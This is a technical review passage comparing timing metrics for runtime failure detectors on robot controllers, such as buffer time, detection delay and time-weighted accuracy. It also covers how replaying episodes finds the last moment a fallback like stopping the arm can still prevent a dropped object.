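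### Early and late alarms in the robot-arm tests

Haider and colleagues show their buffer times as bar charts, with the number of steps between alarm and event along the horizontal axis. The caption describes bar height as a "percentage of timesteps", which could mean the share of events whose first alarm came that many steps earlier, or could mean that every flagged step before an event adds to a bar.

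The two readings can give quite different charts. Suppose a detector flags the steps 10, 9 and 8 steps before a drop. Counting by event gives one buffer of 10 steps. Counting by time step gives three entries with an average of 9 steps, and a detector that kept firing until the drop would add many shorter entries. That detector would look worse than one that fired only 10 steps before the drop, although both would have given the fallback the same warning.

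The first reading is more likely. The caption counts an alarm after the event as not detected, which makes sense for an event but hardly for a single time step. The paper also reports, for each disturbance, how often an alarm came while stopping the arm could still help. For the sphere, the rates are 0.58 for the nearest-neighbour detector, 0.69 for the LSTM detector and 0.81 for the dynamics model. These match 21, 25 and 29 of the 36 sphere episodes with a critical drop, so the team appears to have counted events, at least in that analysis.

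On the sphere, the nearest-neighbour and LSTM detectors often raised the alarm only after the drop, despite AUROC scores of 0.97 and 0.98. The same counts put an upper limit on these misses. If the nearest-neighbour detector fired in time for 21 of the 36 drops, it was late or silent for at most 15 (42%). The limit is 11 (31%) for the LSTM detector and 7 for the dynamics model. So the two weaker detectors gave some warning in most cases, but they may have missed many more drops than their AUROC scores suggest.

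When the box was near the table's edges, the order changed. The nearest-neighbour detector raised its alarms earliest, with clearly larger buffers than the other two. There were only 12 drops, however, so each one moves the warning curve by about eight percentage points. Some early alarms may also have come by chance, and the measure counts these the same as justified ones.

### When a disturbance leaves its first trace

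Haider and colleagues explain the differences by the information in the observations. Some disturbances are visible immediately, while others, such as a change in weight, become apparent only after the arm has touched the box. The set-up suggests roughly this order:

| Disturbance | First clear trace | Where a detector can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | first step | in a single state |
| Big box | first step | in a single state |
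| Moving box | first few steps | in the box's movement before contact |
| Sphere | when the gripper pushes or grips it | in how the sphere responds to the gripper |
| Heavy box | when the gripper tries to lift it | in how the box responds to the gripper |

A box near the edge is in an unusual place from the start, so the nearest-neighbour detector can fire before the arm moves. The whole period up to the drop then counts as buffer time. The dynamics model may not fire until the arm reaches so far that something unpredictable happens.

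The advantage reverses with the sphere. A sphere starting to slip out of the gripper may pass through positions that also occur with a box. As when the heavy box slips, the mismatch between the action and its result is unusual, and the dynamics model can detect it one step later. The LSTM detector may have come second because it doesn't receive the actions.

The first trace sets a limit on justified warning. If it appears at step $t_x$, then

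$$t_b \leq t_c - t_x$$

for any alarm that responds to the disturbance. Suppose the gripper first touches the sphere at step 12 and the drop comes at step 25. No detector that relies on the contact can have a buffer of more than 13 steps. A lower threshold might produce an alarm at step 5, but only by chance. To get more warning, the designers would have to add a sensor that registers the difference sooner, such as a camera that distinguishes a sphere from a box.

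Novelty scores in the sphere episodes could rank high enough before contact to give a high AUROC and still stay below the alarm threshold until the sphere slipped. If the steps before contact were indistinguishable from ordinary ones, they should lower the AUROC. But a resting sphere may already differ slightly from a resting box, for example in its rotation readings. Or the approach may produce fairly high novelty scores in every episode, so that these steps rank above most ordinary steps even if nothing in them reveals the sphere.

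Since the nearest-neighbour detector was earliest for the box near the edges and the dynamics model did best on the sphere, designers could run both and act on the first alarm. The combined buffer for each event would then be the larger of the two. Liu and colleagues tested a similar combination, in which one part assesses the current camera image and the other predicts the result of the next actions. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, a robot controller that takes written instructions, the first alarm came on average after 45% of a failed run with the image part alone, 41% with the prediction part alone, and 33% with both. Balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rate and the share of successful runs without a false alarm, was 0.74 for the image part, 0.76 for the prediction part and 0.77 for the combination, so the earlier alarms did not lower overall accuracy in these tasks. However,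 both parts had learned from recordings of failed runs, which an OOD detector does not have.

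## How does buffer time differ from detection delay and other timing scores?

Buffer time is the time between a detector's alarm and the harm. Most published timing scores instead measure the time from the start of the disturbance, or of the run, to the alarm. They measure how soon a detector fires, but not whether it fires early enough before the harm.

### Detection delay

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the disturbance, $t_0$, to the first alarm, $t_d$. Subtracting $t_0$ from both terms of the buffer time links the two measures:

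$$t_b = t_c - t_d = (t_c - t_0) - (t_d - t_0)$$

Buffer time is the time from the disturbance to the event minus the detection delay. For the weakening motor, this is 30 − 8 = 22 steps.

Suppose a detector always fires 20 steps after a disturbance begins, so its detection delay is always 20 steps. If the box falls 60 steps after the disturbance begins, the buffer is 40 steps, which is ample for an arm that only has to stop. If the box falls after 15 steps, the buffer is −5 and the alarm comes too late to prevent the fall.

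The time from disturbance to event depends on the machine, the controller, the disturbance and the definition of harm, but not on the detector as long as the fallback is off. So if two detectors score the same recorded event, the one with the shorter delay has a longer buffer, by the same number of steps. Comparing delays is enough to tell which detector is faster, but not whether either leaves enough time before the event.

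Averages lose more information because they don't show which delay belongs to which event. Suppose one disturbance leads to harm after 10 steps and another after 100. If a detector takes 5 steps to detect the first and 40 to detect the second, the buffers are 5 and 60 steps, and both warnings come before harm. If the delays are swapped, the buffers are −30 and 95 steps, and the first warning comes too late. The mean buffer is 32.5 steps in both cases. Severe disturbances may well be both quicker to detect and quicker to do harm, but researchers have to record both times for each event to find out.

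Unlike buffer time, detection delay can be measured even when no harm occurs. Most of the disturbed robot-arm episodes had no critical drop and therefore no buffer time, but researchers could still have measured the delay of their alarms. Two laboratories can also compare delays without agreeing on what counts as harm.

A long detection delay can come from a slow detector or from a disturbance that takes a while to show, because the delay is counted from the start of the disturbance. The heavy box, for example, is heavy from step 0. If the gripper first touches it at step 12 and the alarm comes at step 14, the delay is 14 steps, although the detector needed only two steps of evidence.

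### A benchmark in which the best-ranked detector was the slowest

*OOD-RL-Bench* reports both accuracy and delay for eight detectors. They monitor a Q-learning controller that lands a simulated spacecraft using eight numbers for its position, movement and leg contact. Each test episode runs for up to 500 steps, and a fault begins at step 166. The tests cover nine kinds of fault, with 20 episodes each. Some faults corrupt the sensor readings, for example with noise, while others change how the craft moves or leave an engine command stuck.

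The main accuracy score is a matched-time AUROC, which compares each novelty score after the start of the fault with the score at the same step of an undisturbed flight. This corrects for scores that rise during an episode even without a fault. The detection delay is the number of steps from the start of the fault to the first alarm after it. An episode without an alarm is given a delay of 334 steps, the time left until step 500.

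| Detector | What it measures | Matched-time AUROC | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model (PEDM) | error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | how rare the state is | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | how much several predictions differ | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
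| Mahalanobis distance | distance from the average state | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | how fast similar stretches drift apart | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | deviations added up over time | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The dynamics-model detector ranks first by AUROC and last by delay, mainly because the benchmark sets its threshold at the highest score in held-out undisturbed data. Most of the other detectors use a high percentile instead, so a few ordinary steps may score above their thresholds.

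This effect can be strong. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 held-out steps have scores below 1 and one has a score of 6, and that every step after a fault has a score of 3. Every faulty step then scores higher than almost all ordinary steps, so the AUROC is close to 1.00. But the threshold is 6, the highest held-out score, so the detector never fires and its delay is 334 steps. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, it would fire on the first faulty step.

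The benchmark contains a real case in which the detector with the higher AUROC was much slower to raise an alarm. When a fault made the craft's movements larger than the controller expected, the dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 and a mean delay of 297.3 steps, while the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899 and a mean delay of 26.9 steps. For a fault that changed the craft's movement only when the main engine fired, the dynamics model's mean delay was exactly 334.0 steps, which means it raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

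Counting misses as 334 steps is better than leaving them out, but the mean then mixes late alarms with misses. A mean of about 300 steps could come from 20 alarms that were all 300 steps late, or from two immediate alarms and 18 misses. The penalty also depends on episode length. If the test stopped at step 300 instead of 500, each miss would count as 134 steps and the slowest detectors would look much better.

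A short delay doesn't always mean good detection either. When old sensor readings replaced current ones, the time-series detector had the shortest delay, 72.6 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533. For the main-engine fault, the cumulative-sum detector was the fastest, at 145.9 steps, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing. Some of these alarms probably came by chance.

These delays can't be converted into buffer times because the benchmark doesn't report whether or when the spacecraft crashed. A crash time would be meaningless for five of the nine faults, because the benchmark creates them by altering the recorded observations after the flight. The controller never receives the faulty readings, so the craft flies normally. The other four faults act during the flight and could cause a crash. The recorded data include rewards and a marker for the end of an episode, so researchers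 could probably work out crash times for these four and subtract the delays.

### Fifteen detectors at a similar false-alarm rate

Mittag and colleagues later used the benchmark's method to compare fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained controllers in each. The environments are the lunar lander, a swinging two-link pendulum, three simulated walking or running robots, and the video game Breakout. The main comparison covers four faults: noisy sensors, sensors that drop out, a sudden shift in the readings, and a stuck actuator. All but one of the detectors have their thresholds at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed steps, so they flag about 5% of those steps.

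With this rule, the dynamics-model detector fires after 12.5 steps on average, compared with 271.9 in the earlier benchmark. The two studies also differ in their environments and faults, but easier faults can't explain all of the gap. Calculated from the earlier benchmark's figures, the detector's mean delay on these same four faults was at least 208 steps. The threshold is therefore probably the main reason for the difference.

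The fastest detector in the study, ACTI, took 11.1 steps to fire. It uses two learned models, one that predicts the next state from the current one and another that works backwards, and it averages its score over the last 20 steps. It was 1.4 steps faster than the dynamics model, but that difference could be due to chance. A version with only the forward model fired about two steps sooner than ACTI.

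As a baseline, a detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would have a mean delay of about 19 steps. Only five of the fifteen detectors were faster. The comparison is unfair to the other ten in one respect. The delay score ignores alarms before the fault, but in operation the first such alarm would hand control to the fallback. Random alarms would do this on almost every flight, while a real detector's false alarms tend to come in clusters, so they interrupt fewer flights.

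In the same study, smoothing ACTI's score by averaging it over 20 steps, instead of using only the current score, raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity, but it also increased the mean delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. If the alarms precede a harmful event, those four extra steps shorten the buffer by the same amount. That hardly matters if the harm takes 60 steps to arrive, but it could eliminate the warning if the harm takes five.

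In another change, the team compared each score with the normal level for that step of the episode instead of a single normal level. This raised the AUROC by only 0.009 but made alarms come 16 steps sooner on average, so someone who looked only at the AUROC might have thought the change not worth making.

Like the earlier benchmark, the study measures time from the start of the fault and does not record when harm occurs. Its penalty for a miss also depends on episode length. Episodes last 500 steps in two environments and 1,000 in the others, and the fault always begins a third of the way through. A miss therefore counts as about 333 steps in the lunar lander and about 667 in the walking robots.

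### Scores that count from the start of the run

Monitors for robot controllers that follow written instructions usually try to predict whether the robot will fail its task, whatever the reason. Their test runs often contain no deliberate disturbance. Without a disturbance start time $t_0$, researchers can't measure detection delay, so they measure how far into the run the first alarm comes.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, estimate how much of a task remains from the controller's internal activations. Their monitor raises an alarm when the estimate falls too far behind the schedule of a typical successful run. They define detection time as the average time of the first alarm over failed runs in which the monitor fired:

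$$\mathbb{E}\left[T_\delta \mid \text{run failed},\ T_\delta \leq H\right]$$

Here $T_\delta$ is the time of the first alarm at threshold $\delta$, and $H$ is the longest time allowed for the task. The second condition excludes all misses, so this average has the same drawback as a mean buffer over warned events.

Elsewhere the paper describes the average as running over "failed rollouts", which could include misses, but the results fit the formula better. The monitor Robometer detected 33% of failures at a 5% false-positive rate, with a mean detection time of 0.67 of an episode. If each of the 67% it missed had counted as a full episode, the misses alone would account for the entire mean. Every actual detection would then have to be at time zero, but most came in the second half of the episode. This argument assumes that the detection rate and mean detection time were measured at similar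 thresholds.

The progress monitor caught 64% of failures, with a mean detection time of 0.60. The monitor's lead over Robometer looks small, at 0.07 of an episode, even though the monitor caught nearly twice as many failures. On the same assumption, counting each miss as a full episode would give about 0.74 for the progress monitor and 0.89 for Robometer, which doubles the gap.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also report the share of all failures caught by the end of each quarter of the episode. For their own monitor, these shares are 0%, 19%, 54% and 64%. They are more informative than the mean because they include misses in the denominator and show how detections build up. They resemble a warning curve, except that time is measured forward from the start of the episode instead of back from the harm.

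Every failed run in the paper has a hand-labelled failure step, and some of the real-robot tasks had a clear harmful event, such as spilling coffee beans. The paper uses these labels only to compute an AUROC for single steps. Subtracting the step of each first alarm from the labelled failure step would have given buffer times, at least for failures with a definite moment of harm.

### Combining earliness and accuracy in one number

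Liu and colleagues combine their mean alarm time with false alarms in their main score, balanced time-weighted accuracy (bTWA). If $\bar{T}$ is the mean alarm time, as a fraction of the run and with misses set to one, and $N$ is the share of successful runs without an alarm, the score is

$$\text{bTWA} = \frac{(1 - \bar{T}) + N}{2}$$

The score gives more credit for a detected failure the earlier the alarm comes, and no credit for a missed one. A monitor that fires on the first step of every run scores 0.5, because it detects every failure as early as possible but raises a false alarm on every successful run. A monitor that never fires also scores 0.5.

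The false-alarm term is needed because earliness alone is easy to achieve. In tests with $\pi_0$, a controller that carried out simulated household tasks, a monitor called Diff-DAgger raised the earliest alarms, on average 16% of the way through a failed run, but its bTWA was only 0.454. Putting both figures into the formula gives $N \approx 0.07$, so it raised a false alarm in about 93% of successful runs.

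The formula also gives equal weight to firing a tenth of a run earlier in every failure and cutting false alarms from, say, 30% of successful runs to 20%. That weighting may be reasonable for comparing general-purpose monitors, but it isn't based on how much harm a particular accident or interruption would cause.

Liu and colleagues adopted their evaluation from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), whose results illustrate the problem. The paper's monitor fires only when both the observations and the planned actions look unusual, and it still predicted 91% of failures. It had a higher time-weighted accuracy than a version that fired when either looked unusual, mainly because it had far fewer false alarms. But Römer and colleagues suggest that the lower-scoring version may be preferable where failures could endanger people or damage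 expensive objects, because it fires sooner and misses fewer failures.

Neither $\bar{T}$ nor bTWA depends on when the harm occurs. Suppose two failed runs each last 200 steps, and a robot drops a glass at step 50 in the first and step 180 in the second. An alarm at step 100 earns half the possible credit in both runs, but its buffer is −50 steps in the first and +80 in the second. For a supplementary timing analysis, Liu and colleagues used an AI model to estimate when failures began, but their main scores don't include these estimates.

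*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) proposes AUCPDT, a score that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is an area under a curve that combines precision, recall and detection time, and lower values are better. Since recall is the share of failures caught, misses should make the score worse. Each run has only a success or failure label, available at the end, so the score can't identify late alarms because it has no record of when harm occurred.

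The results confirm that timing adds information beyond precision and recall. In a real-robot task with cups and the X-VLA controller, a monitor that checks whether successive action plans agree had the best area under the precision–recall curve, 0.98, but the worst AUCPDT of the six monitors tested, 0.42 (lower is better). Another monitor had a smaller area under the precision–recall curve, 0.91, but the best AUCPDT, 0.27. AUCPDT is convenient for comparing designs because it is a single number, but it shares AUROC's limitation of covering many thresholds at once.

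### The same alarms under different scores

In an invented example that compares the scores, four failed runs each last 100 steps, with a disturbance at step 20. Neither of the two monitors raises any false alarms in successful runs.

| Run | Harm at step | Monitor A fires at | Monitor B fires at | Buffer A | Buffer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | 45 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 55 | 15 | −5 |
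| 3 | 90 | 75 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 95 | no alarm | 30 | none | 65 |

Monitor B does better on all four scores. Its mean delay is 20 steps against 38.75, if a miss counts as the 80 steps that remain. Its mean alarm time is 0.40 of a run against 0.45 over detected failures, and 0.40 against 0.59 with misses set to one. Its bTWA is 0.80 against 0.71.

But if the fallback needs 15 steps, monitor A is the better choice, because it gives at least that much warning for three of the four events, while monitor B does so for only two. Monitor B does better on the other scores because it fires very early in the runs where the harm comes late, which makes up for firing slightly too late in the other two. If the fallback needed 20 steps, monitor B would be better, because none of monitor A's warnings would be long enough, so choosing between the monitors requires knowing their buffers.

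| Score | Counts from | Missed failures | Alarms after the harm | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer time, shown as a warning curve | the harm, backwards | stay in the denominator | count as misses | For what share of harmful events was there at least this much warning? |
| Detection delay (*OOD-RL-Bench*; Mittag and colleagues) | start of the disturbance | count as the time left in the episode | count as detections | How quickly does the detector fire after conditions change? |
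| Mean alarm time over detected failures (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | start of the run | drop out of the average | count as detections | When the monitor catches a failure, how far into the run does it fire? |
| Mean alarm time over all failures (Liu and colleagues) | start of the run | count as one full run | count as detections | How early does the monitor fire in failed runs, allowing for misses? |
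| Balanced time-weighted accuracy (Liu and colleagues) | start of the run | earn no credit | earn credit until the run ends | How well does the monitor combine early alarms with few false ones? |
| AUCPDT (Seligmann and colleagues) | presumably the start of the run | should worsen the score through recall | no time of harm to identify them | How well does the monitor combine accuracy and earliness across thresholds? |

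## How much warning is enough to prevent the event?

The required buffer is the least buffer time with which a given fallback still prevents the event. In the last example, monitor A was the better choice if the required buffer was 15 steps, and monitor B if it was 20. For the weakening motor, the last useful stop was at step 25 and the fall was at step 40, so the required buffer was 15 steps. The alarm came 22 steps before the fall, seven more than required.

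An ordinary recording shows when the alarm and the drop occurred, but not whether stopping the arm at step 24 or step 26 would have prevented the drop. To find out, researchers have to rerun the episode and stop the arm at those steps.

### Replaying an episode backwards

Haider and colleagues did this for every robot-arm episode with a critical drop, recreating the starting conditions exactly. They assume the simulator is deterministic, and the controller's parameters are frozen, so the arm repeats its movements and drops the box at the same step $t_c$ as before.

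They then let the controller act until one step before the drop and switched to the fallback, which was not to move any of the arm's motors. If the box still dropped, they ran the episode again and switched two steps before the drop, then three, if necessary all the way back to the start. The search ended at the first switch that avoided the drop. If that switch came at step $t_I$, the required buffer is

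$$b_{\text{req}} = t_c - t_I$$

For the weakening motor, every replay with a switch from step 39 back to step 26 would end with the box on the floor, but the replay with a switch at step 25 would not. If even a switch at the very start fails, no warning is long enough for this fallback.

The method tests the fallback instead of asking an expert to judge when the failure could no longer be prevented. An expert could miss that moment because it may look harmless. Suppose the gripper holds a heavy box 15 cm above the table. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but if the arm stops, the box stays in the air and may still slip out.

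The search ends at the latest switch that works, so it doesn't check whether earlier switches work too. Suppose the arm lifts a loosely gripped box to 15 cm and then lowers it to 5 cm. Stopping the arm at 5 cm avoids a critical drop, because a fall onto the table only counts as critical from more than 10 cm, but stopping it earlier, at 15 cm, may cause one. An alarm at that earlier moment would have more than the required buffer and still not help. Researchers could check for this with one more replay per alarm, in which the fallback takes over at the step of the alarm.

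### What stopping the arm could prevent

| Disturbance | Mean required buffer (steps) | Critical drops that stopping could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Box position | 9.90 | 11 of 12 |
| Big box | 12.64 | 51 of 52 |
| Sphere | 16.34 | 32 of 36 |
| Heavy box | 18.86 | 30 of 30 |
| Moving box | 20.22 | 27 of 68 |

Across all five disturbances, stopping the arm in time would have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. The paper doesn't say how long a step lasts, so the buffers can't be reliably converted into seconds. But episodes last only about 50 steps, so the fallback needed warning roughly 20% to 40% of an episode in advance.

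The means appear to leave out the drops that stopping the arm could not prevent. For the sphere, dividing 523 steps by the 32 preventable drops gives the mean of 16.34, but no whole number of steps divided by all 36 drops gives that figure. The omission matters most for the moving box, where the mean of 20.22 steps covers only 27 of 68 drops. Stopping the arm would not have prevented the other 41, however early the warning came. The box slides at a constant speed whether or not the arm moves, so in many of these episodes it presumably slid off the table while the arm stood still. A fallback that blocked or caught the box might have prevented some of these drops.

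The heavy box is the opposite case. Stopping could prevent all 30 drops, presumably because a box that the arm doesn't lift stays on the table. But the mean required buffer is almost 19 steps, and the weight leaves no trace in the observations until the gripper tries to lift the box. If the first trace appears at step $t_x$, a detector has only

$$t_I - t_x = (t_c - t_x) - b_{\text{req}}$$

steps in which to raise a justified alarm. If the lift begins at step 12, the box drops at step 33 and the required buffer is 19 steps, the last useful switch is at step 14. The detector then has two steps to notice the weight. With the box near the table's edges, the trace is there from the first step and the fallback needs only about ten steps, so detectors have far more time.

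The mean required buffer is a poor target for a detector because some events require more warning than others. If one drop requires 5 steps of warning and another requires 25, the mean is 15. A detector that always gives 20 steps exceeds the mean but warns early enough for only the first drop. Haider and colleagues therefore compared each alarm with the last step in that episode when a warning would still have been useful.

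### How many drops the detectors caught in time

This comparison gives the in-time detection rate, which is the share of events where an alarm came at least the required buffer before the event. Averaged over the five disturbances with equal weight, the rate was 0.52 for the nearest-neighbour detector, 0.55 for the LSTM detector and 0.65 for the dynamics model.

The paper reports only rates, so the table gives counts calculated from them, with the published rates in brackets. The rates give whole-number counts only if the denominator includes every drop, preventable or not. For example, with the box near the table's edges, the dynamics model's rate was 0.75. That is 9 of the 12 drops, but no whole number out of the 11 preventable drops gives 0.75.

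| Disturbance | All drops | Preventable | Nearest-neighbour | LSTM | Dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 52 | 51 | 43 (0.83) | 49 (0.94) | 51 (0.98) |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 3 (0.10) | 4 (0.13) | 13 (0.43) |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 21 (0.58) | 25 (0.69) | 29 (0.81) |
| Box position | 12 | 11 | 11 (0.92) | 8 (0.67) | 9 (0.75) |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 12 (0.18) | 22 (0.32) | 20 (0.29) |
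| Total | 198 | 151 | 90 | 108 | 122 |

The detectors differ much more here than in AUROC. For the heavy box, the AUROC scores of the dynamics model and the nearest-neighbour detector were only 0.02 apart, but the dynamics model caught 13 drops in time and the nearest-neighbour detector only 3. (All three detectors also raised many false alarms.)

Of all 198 drops, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 45% in time, the LSTM detector 55% and the dynamics model 62%. Of the 151 preventable drops, they caught 60%, 72% and 81% in time, respectively.

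A detector's catch rate should be calculated over the preventable drops only, because an earlier alarm would have changed nothing in the other 47 episodes. Even a perfect detector would catch only 76% of all drops, and only 40% of those with the moving box. The dynamics model's rate of 0.29 for the moving box therefore understates its performance, since it caught 20 of the 27 drops that any alarm could have helped prevent.

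When judging the whole system of controller, detector and fallback, the denominator should be all drops, because someone working next to the arm wants to know how many boxes will fall, whatever the reason. With the dynamics model and a fallback that stops the arm, 76 of the 198 drops would remain. An earlier alarm could have helped in 29 of these, but only a different fallback or controller could have helped in the other 47. For the heavy box, all 17 remaining drops are detection failures, so a force sensor in the gripper might help. For the moving box, 41 of the 48 remaining drops need a better fallback.

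The share of preventable drops caught in time can mislead on its own, because a weaker fallback can raise it. Suppose a fallback could prevent only the ten easiest drops and the detector caught all ten in time. The detector would score 100%, even though 188 boxes would still fall. A study should therefore report the number of preventable events next to the detector's score.

Using only the preventable drops as the denominator may still be slightly harsh on detectors. In some heavy-box episodes, the arm may have had to stop before the gripper tried to lift the box in order to prevent the drop. At that point, a detector limited to the 25 observed numbers would have had no evidence of a problem.

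### When the same state can end in success or failure

On a real robot, or with a controller that chooses its actions partly at random, the same intervention from the same state may work once and fail the next time, so a single replay can't identify the last useful step. Researchers have to estimate how often the intervention works at each step and decide what success rate is good enough.

In RESCUE, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues do this by rerunning episodes from saved states. While a simulated robot arm attempts a task, they save the complete state of the simulator and the controller every eight or ten steps. They then restore each saved state and run the rest of the episode several times, with small random disturbances to the controller's arm commands. They compare letting the controller continue with running a scripted recovery first. In the recovery, the arm freezes, then lowers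 and opens its gripper if the last gripper command meets a set condition, then pulls back. The script takes 20 or 30 steps, after which the controller resumes.

Each saved state first gets four branches per intervention, and those near the limit get 16. Since a few successes could be luck, the team doesn't use the raw share of successful branches. For $k$ successes in $K$ branches, it takes the 25th percentile of a distribution over the plausible success probabilities:

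$$\hat{Q} = \text{25th percentile of } \operatorname{Beta}\!\left(k + \tfrac{1}{2},\; K - k + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

This gives about 0.35 for two successes in four branches and about 0.58 for three. A state counts as recoverable if the value is at least 0.5, which requires at least three successes in four branches or ten in 16. The recoverability horizon is the latest saved state that meets this criterion.

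The results for one controller, OpenVLA-OFT, depend strongly on the intervention. Of 66 failed episodes of altered tasks, 14 had a recoverable state if the controller continued, 33 had one with the scripted recovery, and 32 had none with either. The median horizon was step 44 with continuing and step 64 with the script, in episodes of 220 steps. In the 13 episodes with a horizon for both interventions, the script's horizon was later by a median of 40 steps, although it was earlier in two.

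With the other controller, $\pi_{0.5}$, the script did not help. Continuing and the script each made 25 of 55 failures recoverable, but the median horizon was step 90 with continuing and step 70 with the script. When the team weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51 at one noise level, and from 51 to 41 out of 87 at a higher one. This may be partly because the script uses up 20 or 30 of the steps left for the task.

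These horizons measure something different from the robot arm's required buffers, because a branch succeeds only if the robot finishes its task before the time limit. Stopping the arm permanently prevented 151 drops in the tests by Haider and colleagues, but it would count as a failure in every branch. The horizons also depend on how the time limit is set. In a supplementary test with $\pi_{0.5}$, starting a new time limit after the intervention moved the horizon by a median of 30 steps and changed the classification of 29 of 55 episodes. A horizon for a safety-critical event would need branches scored by whether harm occurs.

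Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also checked whether the probability of recovery always declines as an episode goes on. They ran 32 branches from every saved state of 20 failed episodes. In 8 of the 20, the success rate of the scripted recovery fell and later rose again by more than chance would explain. This happened in none of the episodes when the controller continued. An alarm before the horizon can therefore fall in a stretch where the scripted recovery doesn't work, which is the same gap as in the backward search.

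An early horizon can also make a monitor look slow. In the OpenVLA-OFT tests, alarms raised at random times came after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable failures. If a monitor's alarms are late just as often, its timing is no better than chance, but the main obstacle may be how little time was available.

### Finding the last useful stop on a real robot

For *PREFAIL*, a team at the University of Southern California used a physical robot to measure the latest moment when a fallback can still prevent the event. The robot carries an object on a flat tray at the highest speed its joints allow, with only friction holding the object in place. The event is the object falling off the tray, and the fallback is the robot's emergency stop. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call this measurement an actionable intervention window, which closes at the last moment when stopping the robot still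 keeps the object from falling.

The team searches for this moment by repeatedly halving an interval. It repeats the movement and triggers the emergency stop halfway to the fall. The next trial stops later if the object stayed on the tray and earlier if it fell. For a fall at step 200, this takes about eight trials, whereas a step-by-step search could take up to 200. Fewer trials help on a real robot because someone has to put the object back after each one. The dataset contains 254 real movements and 5,775 simulated ones.

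Halving the interval is reliable only if every stop works up to a single point and none works after it. Suppose a stop works up to step 10, fails from step 11 to 20, works again from step 21 to 25 and then fails until the fall at step 40. The first trial, at step 20, fails, so the search moves earlier and settles on step 10, while the backward search would find step 25. A single point seems plausible for an object that slides steadily off a tray, but assuming one would often be wrong for the scripted recovery in RESCUE.

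Unlike the in-time detection rate, *PREFAIL* counts an alarm after the last useful stop as a false positive, even though the failure was real. Late alarms lower precision but do not affect recall (the share of failures found). A monitor that caught five of ten failures in time and five too late would have 100% recall, 50% precision and an in-time detection rate of 50%.

The published scores still allow an estimate of the in-time rate, because there can't be more late alarms than false positives. In simulation, the most accurate version of the monitor had a precision and a recall of 0.995, so it caught at least 99% of failures in time. On the real robot, the best version had an average precision of 0.944 and recall of 0.985, which imply that it caught roughly 93% or more in time. These results are excellent, but unlike an OOD detector, the monitor learned from recordings of the same kind of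 failure, each marked with the last moment when stopping would have helped.

The study's timeliness score is the time of the alarm divided by the time of the last useful stop. The best value is 1.0, so later alarms score better up to that limit, because interrupting a fast robot early wastes production time. The average on the real robot was about 0.93. If the last useful stop came 0.70 seconds into a movement, an alarm at 93% of that time would leave about 0.05 seconds to respond, or one and a half frames of the robot's cameras. An alarm that late helps only if the response is almost immediate.

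In a demonstration, the robot slowed down as the estimated risk rose instead of making an emergency stop. A movement that had ended in a fall after 0.86 seconds now succeeded in 1.3 seconds, against a planned 1.2. It would have taken at least 1.8 seconds if the robot had moved slowly from the beginning. But slowing down is a different fallback from an emergency stop, so the marked times don't show how early the robot has to start slowing down.

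### A deadline that includes the response time

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies a mobile robot that does household tasks in simulated kitchens. Its controller plans 50 actions at a time and carries them out without looking at new camera images. A monitor predicts the images the cameras should record if the actions work, and raises an alarm when the actual images differ too much from the prediction. After an alarm, the same controller rewrites the rest of the plan.

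The study defines an irreversibility time $\tau_{\text{irrev}}$, after which none of the tested ways of rewriting the plan can still make the task succeed. Rewriting takes $d_{\text{lat}}$ steps, during which the robot continues with the old plan. The study subtracts this delay from the warning, which leaves an effective lead of

$$\ell = \tau_{\text{irrev}} - (t_d + d_{\text{lat}})$$

for an alarm at step $t_d$. An alarm is timely if this lead is positive and the alarm didn't come before the disturbance. The second condition excludes lucky early alarms.

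The robot acts ten times a second and needs three steps to rewrite a plan. At a setting that interrupted about 5% of normal runs, the monitor raised timely alarms in 77.9% of disturbed runs, with an effective lead of 13.2 steps, or 1.3 seconds. A timely alarm helps only if the fallback then does the right thing, and successful repairs were much less common than timely alarms. A single rewrite rescued only 16.9% of the runs that would otherwise have failed, and with repeated rewrites the robot completed 47.6% of disturbed runs.

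The severity of the disturbance had opposite effects on detection and repair:

| Severity | Timely alarms | Recoverable runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 71.2% | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| Medium | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.8% |
| Heavy | 82.0% | 42.1% | 34.2% |

Heavy disturbances were the easiest to detect and the hardest to repair. Under heavy disturbances, the share of timely alarms is almost twice the share of recoverable runs, so the two columns probably have different denominators. If the timely-alarm column covers only recoverable runs, it measures the monitor's performance, much like the 81% for the dynamics model on the robot arm. For failures that arose without a deliberate disturbance, the study reports timely alarms in 70.4% of all 186 failures and in 78.4% of the 139 that seemed repairable.

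### The required buffer belongs to the fallback and the situation

All four studies find the deadline by testing an intervention, without needing a detector. With the robot arm, the same fallback needed about 10 steps of warning for one disturbance and 20 for another. In RESCUE, trying a different intervention from the same saved states more than doubled the number of recoverable failures. The required warning time therefore depends on both the fallback and the situation. A manufacturer can report how early a detector fired in a set of tests, but a claim that it fires "early enough" makes sense only for a stated fallback and conditions.

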